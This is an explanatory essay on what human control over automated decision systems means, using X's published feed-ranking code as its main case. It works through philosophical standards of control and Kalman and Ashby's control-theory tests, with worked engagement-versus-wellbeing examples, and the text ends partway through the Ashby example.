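# What counts as human control over an automated decision system

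## The systems, the people and six powers of control

An automated decision system is software that ranks, scores, approves or acts without a person making each decision. Banks use these systems to score loan applicants, welfare agencies to select claims for inspection, and trading firms to buy and sell shares. The ones most people encounter every day are ranking systems, or recommender systems, which choose and order the posts, videos or products that a platform shows each user. Designing and running an automated decision system does not necessarily mean controlling it, partly because "control" covers several abilities, which different people often hold.

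The larger question is whether automation moves power from people to AI or from some people to others. A feed that nobody could steer would be a small example of people losing power to software, which some writers on AI risk call gradual disempowerment. If a few executives steered the feed for everybody else, people would still hold the power, but fewer of them would share it.

### How a ranking system produces a feed

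X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). Outsiders can therefore follow its default feed, For You, from request to result, but they cannot confirm that X runs the published code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) points out that all such releases have this limit.

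When a reader opens the feed, the system gathers posts it might show, called candidates. X (2026) describes two main sources in the README for its code. A store called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the reader follows. A model called Phoenix searches all other posts. It turns the reader's history and each post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the reader's. Filters then remove duplicates, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked and posts with words she has muted. A few thousand candidates enter this process for each new request, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog analysis of the code that X published in August 2026.

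Next, a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, uses the reader's past behaviour to predict how likely they are to like each candidate post, reply to it, repost it, block its author or report it. X's README listed 15 such reactions in May 2026, and the August code has about sixty. X also states in the README that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb from the system. No one at X has written down what makes a post relevant to a reader, so engineers can't look up a rule that explains why one post outscored another.

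The system then combines the predictions into one number:

Score = Σ (weight × probability of the reaction)

Likes and replies carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. People set these weights, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes them as a design choice that a platform can easily change.

After scoring the posts, the system applies a set of final rules that can change their ranking. To keep one author from filling the feed, it cuts the score of that author's second post to 62.5%, the third to 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the reader does not follow keep 75% of their score. Another step spreads out similar posts. The top 50 then go through visibility checks, which can drop a post or put it behind a warning, and the reader gets 35. Following an author removes 26 of these checks. The order can still change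 after that, because X places advertisements only beside posts it classes as safe for brands.

After that the feed becomes a loop. X records what the reader does with the posts and adds it to the history the model uses to make its next predictions about her. The model also learns from such records. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the August release, notes that the release includes the code X uses to train Phoenix for live use. Retraining thus relies on reactions to posts that an earlier version of the model picked, since readers cannot like posts they were never shown. Over many rounds the feed comes to reflect both readers' habits and the model's earlier guesses, in proportions that nobody chose.

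Credit and benefits scoring treats each case separately. The software estimates, for example, the chance that an applicant will miss payments, and a cut-off turns that estimate into a yes or a no. The applicant usually knows that a decision was made, and a clerk can open her file, find a wrong income figure and replace the answer. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, count appeals from automated judgments to human review among the ways to remedy errors after the fact. A feed gives its reader no such definite decision to appeal. There is no correct order for 35 posts, the reader never sees the posts that were left out, and any harm may come from the combined effect of many small choices. Power over single decisions can therefore be very useful in lending but of little use in ranking.

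### Owners, engineers and users

Owners are the executives and controlling shareholders who can order a system changed or stopped. At X, this is mainly Elon Musk. Engineers are the people a firm employs to build, test or run the system, and users are the people who receive its decisions, such as the readers of a feed or the applicants for a loan. One person may fill two of these roles. For example, an X engineer who reads the For You feed is also a user. Regulators and outside researchers fill none of the three roles, but they can also hold some power over a system.

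Owners and engineers can hold different powers over a system, even when they work for the same company. Leibniz HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* records repeated criticism that Musk has increased his own reach on the platform. Whether or not the criticism is accurate, an owner who cannot write ranking code depends on an engineer to write it, and that engineer may have no authority to release it.

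### The six powers

Control over an automated decision system consists of the powers to understand it, predict its effects, choose its objective, intervene, reverse its effects and switch it off. A person may have any one of these powers with little or none of the other five.

Understanding is knowledge of how the system turns inputs into decisions. Bekavac and Mayer gained a good deal of it from outside X by reading about 615,000 lines of the company's 2025 code. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the component responsible. In 13 places they could trace no further because X had not released the relevant models, services, label lists or settings. The missing settings included the ranking weights then in use, though Twitter had disclosed an earlier set in 2023 and X published a newer one in August 2026. This knowledge did not let them change the feed,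 and no one can tell what a change would do just by reading the code. For example, Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* explains that the gain in reach could have been less than twofold or more than fourfold, because reach depends on a feedback loop between the system and its users.

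Predicting effects means foreseeing what the system, or a change to it, will do. A person can do this without understanding the system. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) ran 1,120 synthetic accounts on X during the 2024 US election and compared the For You feed with the chronological Following feed. For You amplified toxic posts by about 80% for left-leaning accounts and by no significant amount for right-leaning ones. Anyone with those figures could have made a fair guess at what the next new account would see without knowing why.

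An objective is the quantity that engineers build or tune a system to increase, such as replies or time spent. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) treats the power to define goals as one half of human agency over AI and the final say over crucial choices as the other. A manager can have the power to set the objective and little else. She might set a target of more replies for the quarter but be unable to read the ranking code or halt anything without her superiors' consent. If the extra replies turn out to be quarrels, she will find out no sooner than anyone else.

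Intervening means changing what a running system does, in one decision or in many. For example, a user who mutes a word on X intervenes in her own feed, because a filter removes posts containing that word before the model scores any posts. This works even if she doesn't know that a model exists.

Reversing means undoing effects that have already happened. Manheim and Homewood observe that a bank, for example, can reverse a fraudulent payment if it discovers the fraud in time. The clerk who restores the money may have had no chance to stop the payment and no say in how the fraud detector works.

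Switching off means ending the system's operation, for everyone or for oneself. An X reader can switch off the ranking for herself by leaving For You for the chronological feed, but this does not undo what the ranking has already done. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises an experiment with nearly 5,000 users in which turning on For You appeared to shift political opinions in a conservative direction. The effect persisted after people went back to the chronological feed.

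Someone who holds only some of the six powers has partial control. Whether that counts as control depends on what the control is for. Philosophers draw a useful distinction here between guidance control (acting from one's own reasons-responsive mechanism) and regulative control (also having the power to bring about something else).

### Influence, ownership, responsibility and oversight

In a 1981 book on corporate power, the economist Edward Herman defined control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Manheim and Homewood draw on that definition in their account of AI. Several things that resemble control do not meet this definition.

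A reader influences her feed constantly, mostly without meaning to. If she starts liking posts about gardening, the pool of candidate posts should move, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes, but she cannot choose where it ends up. Large groups have little more control. According to the comments in X's code that Antipov reports, a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, so a wave of complaints does not simply bury a post for everyone. Complaints from people who reached the post through a direct link should not have the same effect. Outside programmers can also influence the system by submitting code, though X's engineers decide whether to accept it. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* excerpts an interview in which Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that the engineers will consider such code.

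Ownership gives a person the right to issue orders, but those orders may not produce the intended result. Engadget quotes Musk as writing about the code that X published in January 2026, "We know the algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements." He could presumably have ordered the feed shut off that day, but an order alone could not make it good.

Legal responsibility is different again, because a firm can be liable for an outcome that nobody in it knew how to prevent. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, and it names the design of recommender systems as a factor in those risks. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for three breaches, concerning the paid blue checkmark, the advertising repository and researchers' access to data. Bekavac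 and Mayer point out that none of the breaches concerned ranking. A fine may give owners a reason to seek control over a feed, but it does not give them the knowledge needed to control it.

Oversight is the hardest of these to distinguish from control, and regulatory texts often use the two words interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for technical or managerial measures that aim to prevent failures before or during operation. They use "oversight" for work done after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid the next one. On this view, a fixed limit on the dose an infusion pump can deliver is control, and a later review of the pump's logs is oversight. An overseer still needs some means of control to prevent a failure.

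Their factory example suggests that this boundary depends largely on where one draws the edge of the system. An inspector at the end of an automated production line rejects faulty items. She is a control inside the system if it includes both her and the line, but she oversees it from outside if the system is the line alone.

Reversing is the only one of the six powers that Manheim and Homewood would class mostly as remedial oversight rather than control. It is still reasonable to count it as a power of control over a feed, because a feed runs continuously and its past results affect its later ones. Undoing yesterday's effects is therefore also a way of steering today's.

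### What a claim of control has to say

With the powers scattered like this, "the company controls its feed" is too vague to check. A claim of control has to specify who controls what, with respect to which outcome, and within what time. Manheim and Homewood similarly propose that firms document, for each method of supervision, the risk it addresses, when it operates, what the people involved do and how it can fail. They write that merely stating that there is a human in the loop does not demonstrate meaningful supervision.

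People need enough time to exercise control. Liu and Xu's account of control calls for informed choices within adequate timeframes, and Manheim and Homewood warn of harms that arrive before a person can understand and react. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X can store a reader's scored candidates for three minutes. If the reader refreshes the feed within that time, X may reuse the old scores, so the reader may not yet see the effect of a correction to the model. This delay usually hardly matters, but it might in an emergency.

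The outcome matters even more. Going by the published code, X's engineers control whether posts from accounts a reader has blocked appear in the For You feed within one fresh request, because a filter removes such posts before scoring and no prediction by the model can put them back. But the experiment that Nature Asia describes is evidence against the claim that the same engineers controlled the feed's effect on readers' political opinions over the length of the experiment. When the ranking stopped, opinions did not return to where they had been, so anyone at X who wanted to restore them would have needed some means other than the off switch.

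Many outcomes fall between these two. The engineers can cut the score of an author's fourth post to about a third within a single request, but they would have to measure how many fewer people then read that author.

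## Choosing a standard: control as responsibility or as getting results

Two people can agree on who holds which power over a feed and still disagree about whether anyone controls it, because they need the answer for different purposes. A court deciding who is responsible for a harm needs to know whether someone caused it knowingly and for their own reasons. An owner who wants fewer readers to leave the platform mainly needs to know whether she can make that happen. Anyone judging whether a person controls the feed therefore has to state first what the control is for.

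### Control without an alternative

Most people would say that someone controls an action only if they could have done something else. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised a kind of case to show that responsibility, at least, does not require being able to do something else. In a common version, Jones is deciding how to vote. Black wants him to vote for candidate A and has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any sign of deciding for candidate B, the device will make him vote for A. Jones decides on A for his own reasons and votes for A, so the device never acts. He could not have voted for B, yet he seems just as responsible for his vote as he would be without the device, because it played no part in producing the vote.

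Critics point out that the device must rely on an early sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign guarantees his decision, the example assumes that earlier events determine choices, and the dispute is about whether people are responsible under those conditions. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided for B, so he had an alternative. This objection matters less for automated systems than for free will. Many operators know that refusing would change nothing, whether or not determinism is true, and it is still worth asking what they control.

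John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory of responsibility on such cases in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. On their theory, Jones has guidance control because he votes from his own reasons-responsive mechanism, but he lacks regulative control because he could not have voted otherwise. The same is true of a learner driver in a car with dual controls who turns right because she wants to, when the instructor would have forced the car right if she hadn't. She guides the car but has no regulative control over where it goes.

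The mechanism is whatever process actually leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation, and it must be moderately reasons-responsive. According to Veluwenkamp (2022), this means it must lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and cause her to act on some of them in at least some circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may recognise that a person in the street needs help but be unable to act on that reason because his phobia stops him from going outside. To apply the test, we keep the actual mechanism and consider how it would behave if the reasons were different, even if the person could not have brought those circumstances about. Jones passes because his own deliberation, without the device, would have led him to B if he had seen good enough reason.

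The mechanism must also be the person's own. According to *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), this means she must see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for the effects, and she must have suitable evidence for both beliefs. Brainwashing and subliminal persuasion fail this condition even when the behaviour they produce responds well to reasons. A mechanism as crude as a coin toss can meet it, because someone who knowingly settles an important matter this way has chosen to rely on a random process and cannot shift the blame for the result to the coin.

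Suppose a welfare agency's software selects claims for inspection and an officer signs each batch. She reads the batches, agrees with them and would refuse to sign one she thought unfair, but her superior would then sign it instead. If her signature triggers the inspections, she is in Jones's position, with guidance control over the inspections but no regulative control. If the software sends the inspectors whether or not anyone has signed, her approval has no effect on the inspections, and she has guidance control only over her own signature. Endorsing what a system does is therefore not enough for either kind of control over it.

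A risk officer at a trading firm may have the opposite problem. He can halt the trading program but has no say in what it buys. He has regulative control over whether the program trades today, and if he leaves it running for good reasons, he shares responsibility for its running. He has neither kind of control over which shares it buys. Even his control over halting it depends on what he knows. If he can't tell a dangerous run of trades from an ordinary one, he can't recognise the reasons for halting the program, so his decision whether to halt it fails the test of reasons-responsiveness.

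### From a person's mind to a machine

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about processes inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to machines to explain "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and diplomats had used about autonomous weapons without defining it precisely. They argue that when people act through a machine, the machine is part of the mechanism that leads to the action. They support this with a view from cognitive science and philosophy that the mind extends into the tools people use. They conclude that a system must meet two conditions to be under meaningful human control.

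The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To test for this, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and consider what would have happened if things had been different. They give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by tracking snow in the background. It answered correctly as long as the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A system under meaningful control must change its behaviour both when the relevant facts change and when people's reasons do.

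The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able both to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to see that others may fairly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control. A platform could easily end up the same way if its engineers know how the ranking model goes wrong, while the chief executive who publicly takes the blame does not.

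In other respects the conditions are quite permissive. No one has to approve each decision. The system may track the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers rather than its operator's. Planners can help meet the conditions by changing the surroundings, for example by giving driverless cars their own lanes so that they never encounter cyclists. The purpose doesn't have to be good. A commander who deliberately makes an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war satisfies both conditions, which is part of why he is guilty.

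In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) argue that the usual engineering notion of control is not enough. In traffic psychology, John Michon divided driving into planning a route, manoeuvring and operating the car from moment to moment. If control at any of these levels is enough, a passenger who has chosen the destination controls a driverless car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio object that this standard can count people as in control when they hold "very loose reins", because their plans pass through processes they neither understand nor control. An executive who sets a target for a feed and leaves the rest to the model is in a similar position.

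It isn't obvious that an account of a person's own mechanism can stretch this far. The coin toss suggests that it can, because a person is responsible for relying on the coin even though it is outside her head. A lender who writes, tests and uses a simple scoring rule is in a similar position. A ranking system is harder to fit in. When one person deliberates, the knowledge, the decision and the responsibility are all hers. On a platform they may be divided among an engineer, a model and an owner, and the tracing condition in effect requires the firm to bring them back together. "Responding to reasons" also means something different for software. A person can recognise a reason as a reason, whereas software need only vary its output with the right features, and it may pass every test that engineers thought of and fail the next one. The extension does give a usable test of responsibility, but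 the test works because of what it requires of people, and the likeness between machine and mind adds little.

### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition leaves open which reasons a system should track. Veluwenkamp distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that someone acts on, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. He argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons. A drug addict acts on her desires but fails to respond to the good reason to stop. If tracking gets its appeal from theories that explain why she lacks control, it must concern the same reasons as those theories.

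The choice makes a large difference to what a feed shows. A model that predicts what a reader will click on follows her motivating reasons, including ones she later regrets. A model that followed her normative reasons would show her what she has good reason to read, but someone would have to decide that on her behalf. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, illustrates where that could lead with a gambling addict who tells his driverless car to take him to a casino so he can gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse.

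Veluwenkamp raises a further difficulty. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a good reason for one person to bring something about is an equally good reason for everyone. A system that tracked such reasons would track the engineer's, the owner's and the reader's all at once, so tracking could not show which of them was responsible. Veluwenkamp sees three ways out:

- Defenders of tracking can reject those moral theories, which many people accept.
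- They can go back to motivating reasons and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory.
- They can let the tracing condition alone settle who is responsible.

He prefers the last, and it is the most practical choice for platforms too. An investigator can establish whether anyone understood the system and knew they would have to answer for it.

Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to settle a choice. He takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would decide the matter, and it usually doesn't. The same problem arises when hiring software has to rank two applicants with different strengths. Kozlovski finds that three proposals from the literature don't deal with it: tracking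 only normative reasons, restricting the reasons that a system may consider, and giving some kinds of reason priority over others. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that a person in this position can create a reason for one option by committing to it. Software can rank one applicant first without anyone having made such a commitment.

Ranking may be the most extreme example. Good reasons rule out some posts but leave a vast number of acceptable ways to order the rest. The resulting feeds could all satisfy the tracking condition and still differ greatly in whose posts people read. On X, the weights strongly influence which feed a reader gets, so whoever sets them has a power that the tracking condition does not capture.

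### Limits set in advance

Wood (2026) argues that the tracking condition is too strict. He imagines a man whose office thermostat senses how warm he feels and adjusts the room to suit him. One day the man wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, even though a colleague with a medical condition that makes cold dangerous is coming to a meeting there. The thermostat cannot respond to this reason for keeping the room warm. Wood says that the man still controls the thermostat and has just forgotten what he owes his colleague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that the system they mean includes the man as well as the thermostat, but because he forgot, the larger system did not respond either. Wood's verdict is more natural, since the man is to blame only because he controlled the temperature.

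Wood proposes that people can control a system by limiting it beforehand, even if they can do nothing once it is running. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers. A careful commander sets what its sensors must detect before it fires and sends it out at night, when farmers and builders are unlikely to be in the area. She cannot call it back, but Wood counts this as meaningful control if she knows the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do.

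He contrasts such "will-extending" systems with "will-offloading" ones, whose users stop exercising their own judgement. He argues that software that recommends targets often has this effect because people come to trust the recommendation more than themselves. So an analyst who approves every strike may have less control than a commander who set the limits and then could not intervene, even though people commonly assume that a human in the loop means more control.

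Some of X's rules, such as the filter for blocked authors, are limits of this kind. But a limit covers only what someone thought to rule out, and Wood considers it crucial to assume that the system does not learn while in use. A feed at best strains that assumption if engineers keep retraining its model on readers' reactions. Its behavior within the same limits then changes from one version to the next.

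Some philosophers now doubt that the aim should be to find someone responsible. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that when an autonomous machine causes harm, either no one deserves blame, or designers, manufacturers, regulators and others deserve it indirectly. They therefore deny that blame can be due with nobody to bear it. They think the real problem is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) propose looking instead for "control gaps", where an agent's causal control falls short of the control it morally ought to have. If they are right, an inquiry could correctly name the people to blame for a feed without making the feed's readers any safer.

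### Setting and achieving goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control by its results. Someone has control if they can "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. A lottery winner did not control the draw, because she could not reliably win again. The reliability required depends on the case. An engineer may need a machine to run 95% of the time, but no such figure exists for making policies that voters like.

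Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal, which may be a person, a firm or a whole research community, from the system that it uses to get there. They list four things that the entity needs:

- It must be able to set goals and change them.
- It needs a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
- It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, a condition known as requisite variety.
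- The goals of the system's parts must fit together well enough.

This definition depends on whether people can still get what they care about, and does not require control over the AI itself. People can therefore lose control even if no AI gains it. If litigants swamp the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, for example, judges may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts. Most writing about loss of control instead concerns AI systems that escape human constraints. Chin and colleagues' definition also allows people to have control without any power over the AI. A reader who cannot change how her feed is ranked still controls whether she finds out how her friends are doing, because she can phone them.

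The same person can also be in control at one level and not at another. An owner who wants people to spend more time on a platform, and reliably achieves this, controls time spent even if she has no idea how the model works. If she also wants them to be better informed but her firm has no way to measure that, the loop fails at the first step, and she doesn't control how well informed they are.

Some social theorists would say that she controls nothing in either case. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can disturb a complex social system but never command it. They recommend observing how such a system works and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control. Someone who watches a system and intervenes in ways that reliably lead to what she wants is in control, however imperfectly. That seems right,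 because otherwise we couldn't distinguish a government that can bring down inflation from one that can't.

A more serious problem is that people can get everything they want by wanting less. The rule against foregone conclusions excludes goals that would have come about anyway, but a feed may also change what its readers want. Chin and colleagues count recommender systems that radicalise users among the ways in which AI can damage people's ability to set goals. Such damage is hard to check for, because a reader who has learned to enjoy quarrels, and gets plenty of them, may well say that the feed gives her what she wants.

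### Control in reserve

A satisfied reader may also depend entirely on an owner who could change the feed tomorrow. The political philosopher Philip Pettit describes the same pattern in politics. On his view, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will and without proper checks, even if he never does, so a kind master still dominates his slave. More generally, someone who would step in if things went wrong has standby control, even while he does nothing.

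Black has this kind of control over Jones's vote. He never acts, but candidate A gets the vote whatever Jones decides. Someone asking who is responsible for the vote should therefore look at Jones, while someone who wants the next vote to go differently has to deal with Black. These two purposes need different standards of control, so neither man is the single person in control.

Someone with access to a switch has standby control only if she would notice when something goes wrong, be willing to act, and succeed in time. A technician at a data centre could cut the power to a feed, but if she would never do so because of what the feed shows, she has no standby control over its content. A similar question comes up in a dispute about Pettit's theory, which Thomas Simpson argues defeats itself. The theory requires that the people be able to control the state so that it does not dominate them,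 but Simpson argues that this ability would give the people as a whole dominating control over each individual. Lovett and Pettit reject the charge in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. Simpson's argument assumes that the people can work as a team, and large groups often can't. A platform's users could in theory all leave on the same day, but if no one has organised them, it would be strange to say that this gives them control of the feed.

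A person can control the power that someone else has over him. Suppose a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet, and she promises to return it only 24 hours after he asks. If she refuses him a drink tonight, she restricts his choice, but on terms that he set. A reader who lets a platform choose which posts she sees has this kind of control only if she set the terms and can take the choice back.

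Standby control has two weaknesses as a standard. It gives the person control over the boundary at which they would step in, but not over what happens within that boundary. It is also hard to observe, because a year without interventions looks the same whether the owner was watching the feed and approved of it or wasn't watching at all. A firm that claims standby control should therefore be able to point to earlier interventions or realistic drills.

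### Degrees of control, and whether it is good

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, treats control as a matter of degree. A driver who steers a car has more direct control than a passenger who gets the same result by instructing a chauffeur, and a skilled driver who keeps control in bad weather has more robust control than a poor driver who loses it. Nyholm lists five dimensions of control over a thing: whether it follows one's wishes, and whether one understands it, can monitor it, can intervene, and can change or stop it. These resemble the six powers, but they include monitoring and leave out reversing. A person with all five in full, in the widest range of circumstances, would have maximum control. Nyholm notes that people usually have them only to a limited degree, and that different people may have different ones.

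Nyholm also denies that more control is always better. People generally admire self-control and condemn complete control over another person. He is concerned about robots that look human, because wanting to control them completely may represent something bad even if they are only machines. A ranking system affects real people. An owner who could decide exactly what each reader saw and believed would have a great deal of control, much of it over other people. A reader who sets her feed to hide quarrels after midnight exercises something closer to self-control. So it may be good if the owner has only partial control over what readers believe.

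Which standard to use depends on the harm. Tracing suits lending and benefits, where someone ought to answer for a particular refusal. For a feed, whose harms rarely come from a single decision, it is better to start with results and then ask who would step in if they turned bad. The table shows the minimum each standard requires of the six powers. No standard requires reversing in every case, because a person can be responsible for an outcome, or reliably produce it, without being able to undo it.

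| Standard | Understanding | Predicting effects | Choosing the objective | Intervening | Reversing | Switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance control | Enough to recognise reasons for and against | In outline | No | No | No | No |
| Regulative control | As for guidance control | In outline | No | Yes, unless she can switch off | No | Yes, unless she can intervene |
| Tracking and tracing | Yes, by at least one person who can be held responsible | Yes, by the same person | Yes, by someone whose reasons are relevant | No | No | No |
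| Limits set in advance (Wood) | Yes, of the system's weaknesses | Yes, roughly | Yes | Only before the system starts | No | No |
| Setting and achieving goals (Chin and colleagues) | No | Enough to choose attainable goals | Of one's own goals, not necessarily the system's | Yes, but not necessarily in the AI | Only if the goal requires it | Only if the goal requires it |
| Standby control | Enough to notice a failure | Enough to act in time | No | Yes, unless switching off is enough | Only if harm comes before anyone can act | Yes, unless intervening is enough |

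## Checking whether the controller has enough information and enough responses

Most of these standards require somebody to know enough about a system and be able to do enough about it. Two fields offer ways to work out how much is enough: control theory, the branch of mathematics that engineers use to steer aircraft and run chemical plants, and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations. Their tests are better at refuting a claim of control than at proving one. Failing them shows that a person cannot reliably get every outcome she might choose, provided the description of the system is right. She may pass them and still lack the skill, authority or will to control the system.

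### Kalman's rank conditions

The engineer Rudolf Kalman set out the standard tests around 1960. They apply to linear systems, in which effects add up and doubling the causes doubles the effects. Two equations describe such a system:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here x is the state, a list of the quantities that describe the system at time t. The list u holds the input settings, and y holds the measurements. The matrix A describes how the state at one step affects the state at the next, B describes how the inputs affect the state, and C describes how the measurements depend on the state.

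Controllability means that the available inputs can bring the system to any chosen state. Suppose the system starts at zero. After one step its state is B u(0), so the inputs can have moved it only in the directions that B allows. After two steps the first push has passed through A, and the state is AB u(0) + B u(1). Each further step adds another term of this kind. For a state with n quantities, the engineer therefore writes these matrices side by side:

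[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

The rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. The system is controllable exactly when the rank is n. Taking more than n steps adds no new directions, because Aⁿ is always a combination of the lower powers of A.

Observability means that an engineer who knows the equations and the inputs can work out the state from the measurements. The first measurement gives her C x(0). The second gives her CA x(0) after she subtracts the known effect of the inputs, and so on. The system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ also has rank n.

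### One dial for engagement and wellbeing

Imagine a platform whose state consists of its readers' engagement and their wellbeing, each expressed as a difference from its usual level. Every week both differences shrink to 0.9 of what they were. The engineers have one dial, which might be the weight that the ranking system gives to replies. Turning it up by one unit adds 1 to engagement and takes 0.5 from wellbeing:

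engagement next week = 0.9 × engagement + dial

wellbeing next week = 0.9 × wellbeing − 0.5 × dial

B is the column (1, −0.5) and AB is the column (0.9, −0.45), which is 0.9 times B. The controllability matrix therefore has rank 1. Setting engagement and wellbeing independently requires rank 2, so the dial cannot do it.

The engineers cannot control the sum of wellbeing and half of engagement, because the dial's two effects cancel in it. This sum shrinks to 0.9 of its value every week wherever they set the dial. If both quantities start at zero, wellbeing will always be minus half of engagement. Holding the dial at 1 takes engagement towards 10 and wellbeing towards −5. The owner can choose the level of either one, but that choice determines the other, and better engineers could not change this with the same dial.

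Adding a second dial can make it possible to raise engagement without lowering wellbeing. Suppose the second dial adds 1 to wellbeing and leaves engagement alone. B now has the columns (1, −0.5) and (0, 1), and its rank is 2. With the first dial at 1 and the second at 0.5, engagement approaches 10 while wellbeing stays at zero. A second dial with effects (2, −1) would not help, since it does the same as the first at twice the strength. The number of dials therefore doesn't show whether the controller can adjust engagement and wellbeing independently. X's ranking code has about sixty predicted reactions, but if the weights on all of them traded wellbeing for engagement at the same rate, they would act as one dial for this purpose.

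The rank test gives only a yes or a no, and control can be impractical even when the answer is yes. If the second dial had the effects (1, −0.49), the rank would be 2, but the engineers would have to turn the first dial down by 100 and the second up by 100 to raise wellbeing by 1 without changing engagement. A small error in their estimate of either effect would ruin the plan.

The single dial would also pass Kalman's test if wellbeing shrank to 0.8 of its value each week instead of 0.9. The engineers could then move the platform from zero to an engagement of 10 and a wellbeing of 0 by setting the dial to 100 for one week and −80 for the next. But wellbeing would be −50 after the first week, and they could not keep the platform at the target values after reaching them. Passing the test means that some sequence of settings reaches the target, but nobody might be willing to use it.

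### Measuring only engagement

Now suppose the platform measures only engagement. C is the row (1, 0) and CA is the row (0.9, 0), so the observability matrix has rank 1. Two groups of readers with equal engagement, one with a wellbeing of 0 and the other with −20, would produce identical measurements forever. A regular survey of wellbeing adds the row (0, 1) and raises the rank to 2. Combining engagement and wellbeing into one score would not work here, because they fade at the same rate and the engineers could never separate them.

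An engineer can estimate wellbeing from the dial settings. She doesn't know where wellbeing started, but the error this causes shrinks every week, and after 22 weeks less than a tenth of it remains. However, her estimate depends on the figure of −0.5 for the dial's effect, and someone had to measure wellbeing to get that figure. She would also miss anything other than the dial that made readers unhappy.

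Indirect measurement works if wellbeing affects engagement. Say that unhappy readers visit less, so that a tenth of this week's wellbeing carries over into next week's engagement. CA becomes (0.9, 0.1) and the rank rises to 2. The engineer can now infer wellbeing from engagement alone:

wellbeing = 10 × (engagement next week − 0.9 × engagement − dial)

The factor of 10 is a problem because it turns an error of 1 in next week's engagement into an error of 10 in the estimate of wellbeing. A platform that judges readers' satisfaction by whether they come back relies on a similar link, and its estimate gets worse as the link gets weaker.

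Controllability and observability are independent of each other. The second dial without the survey would let the engineers set wellbeing to any level but not know what level it was at, while the survey alone would only let them watch it fall. Real feeds are not linear, and retraining changes the equations, so engineers can trust this kind of analysis only for small changes over short periods. It is still reasonable to expect a firm that claims to control several outcomes at once to show how it measures each outcome and which separate input moves it.

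### Ashby's law

Kalman's conditions leave out everything in the outside world that pushes a system off course. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, dealt with such disturbances in the 1950s by imagining a game. One player chooses a row of a table, which stands for a disturbance. The other player, the controller, sees the choice and picks a column, which stands for her response. The cell where they meet is the outcome. A small version looks like this:

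| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |

The controller wants the same good outcome every time. If that outcome is *a*, she can get it by answering disturbance 1 with response 1 and disturbance 2 with response 2. She can't get *a* against disturbances 3 and 4. The best she can do is make both end in *c* or both in *d*, which leaves two different outcomes overall.

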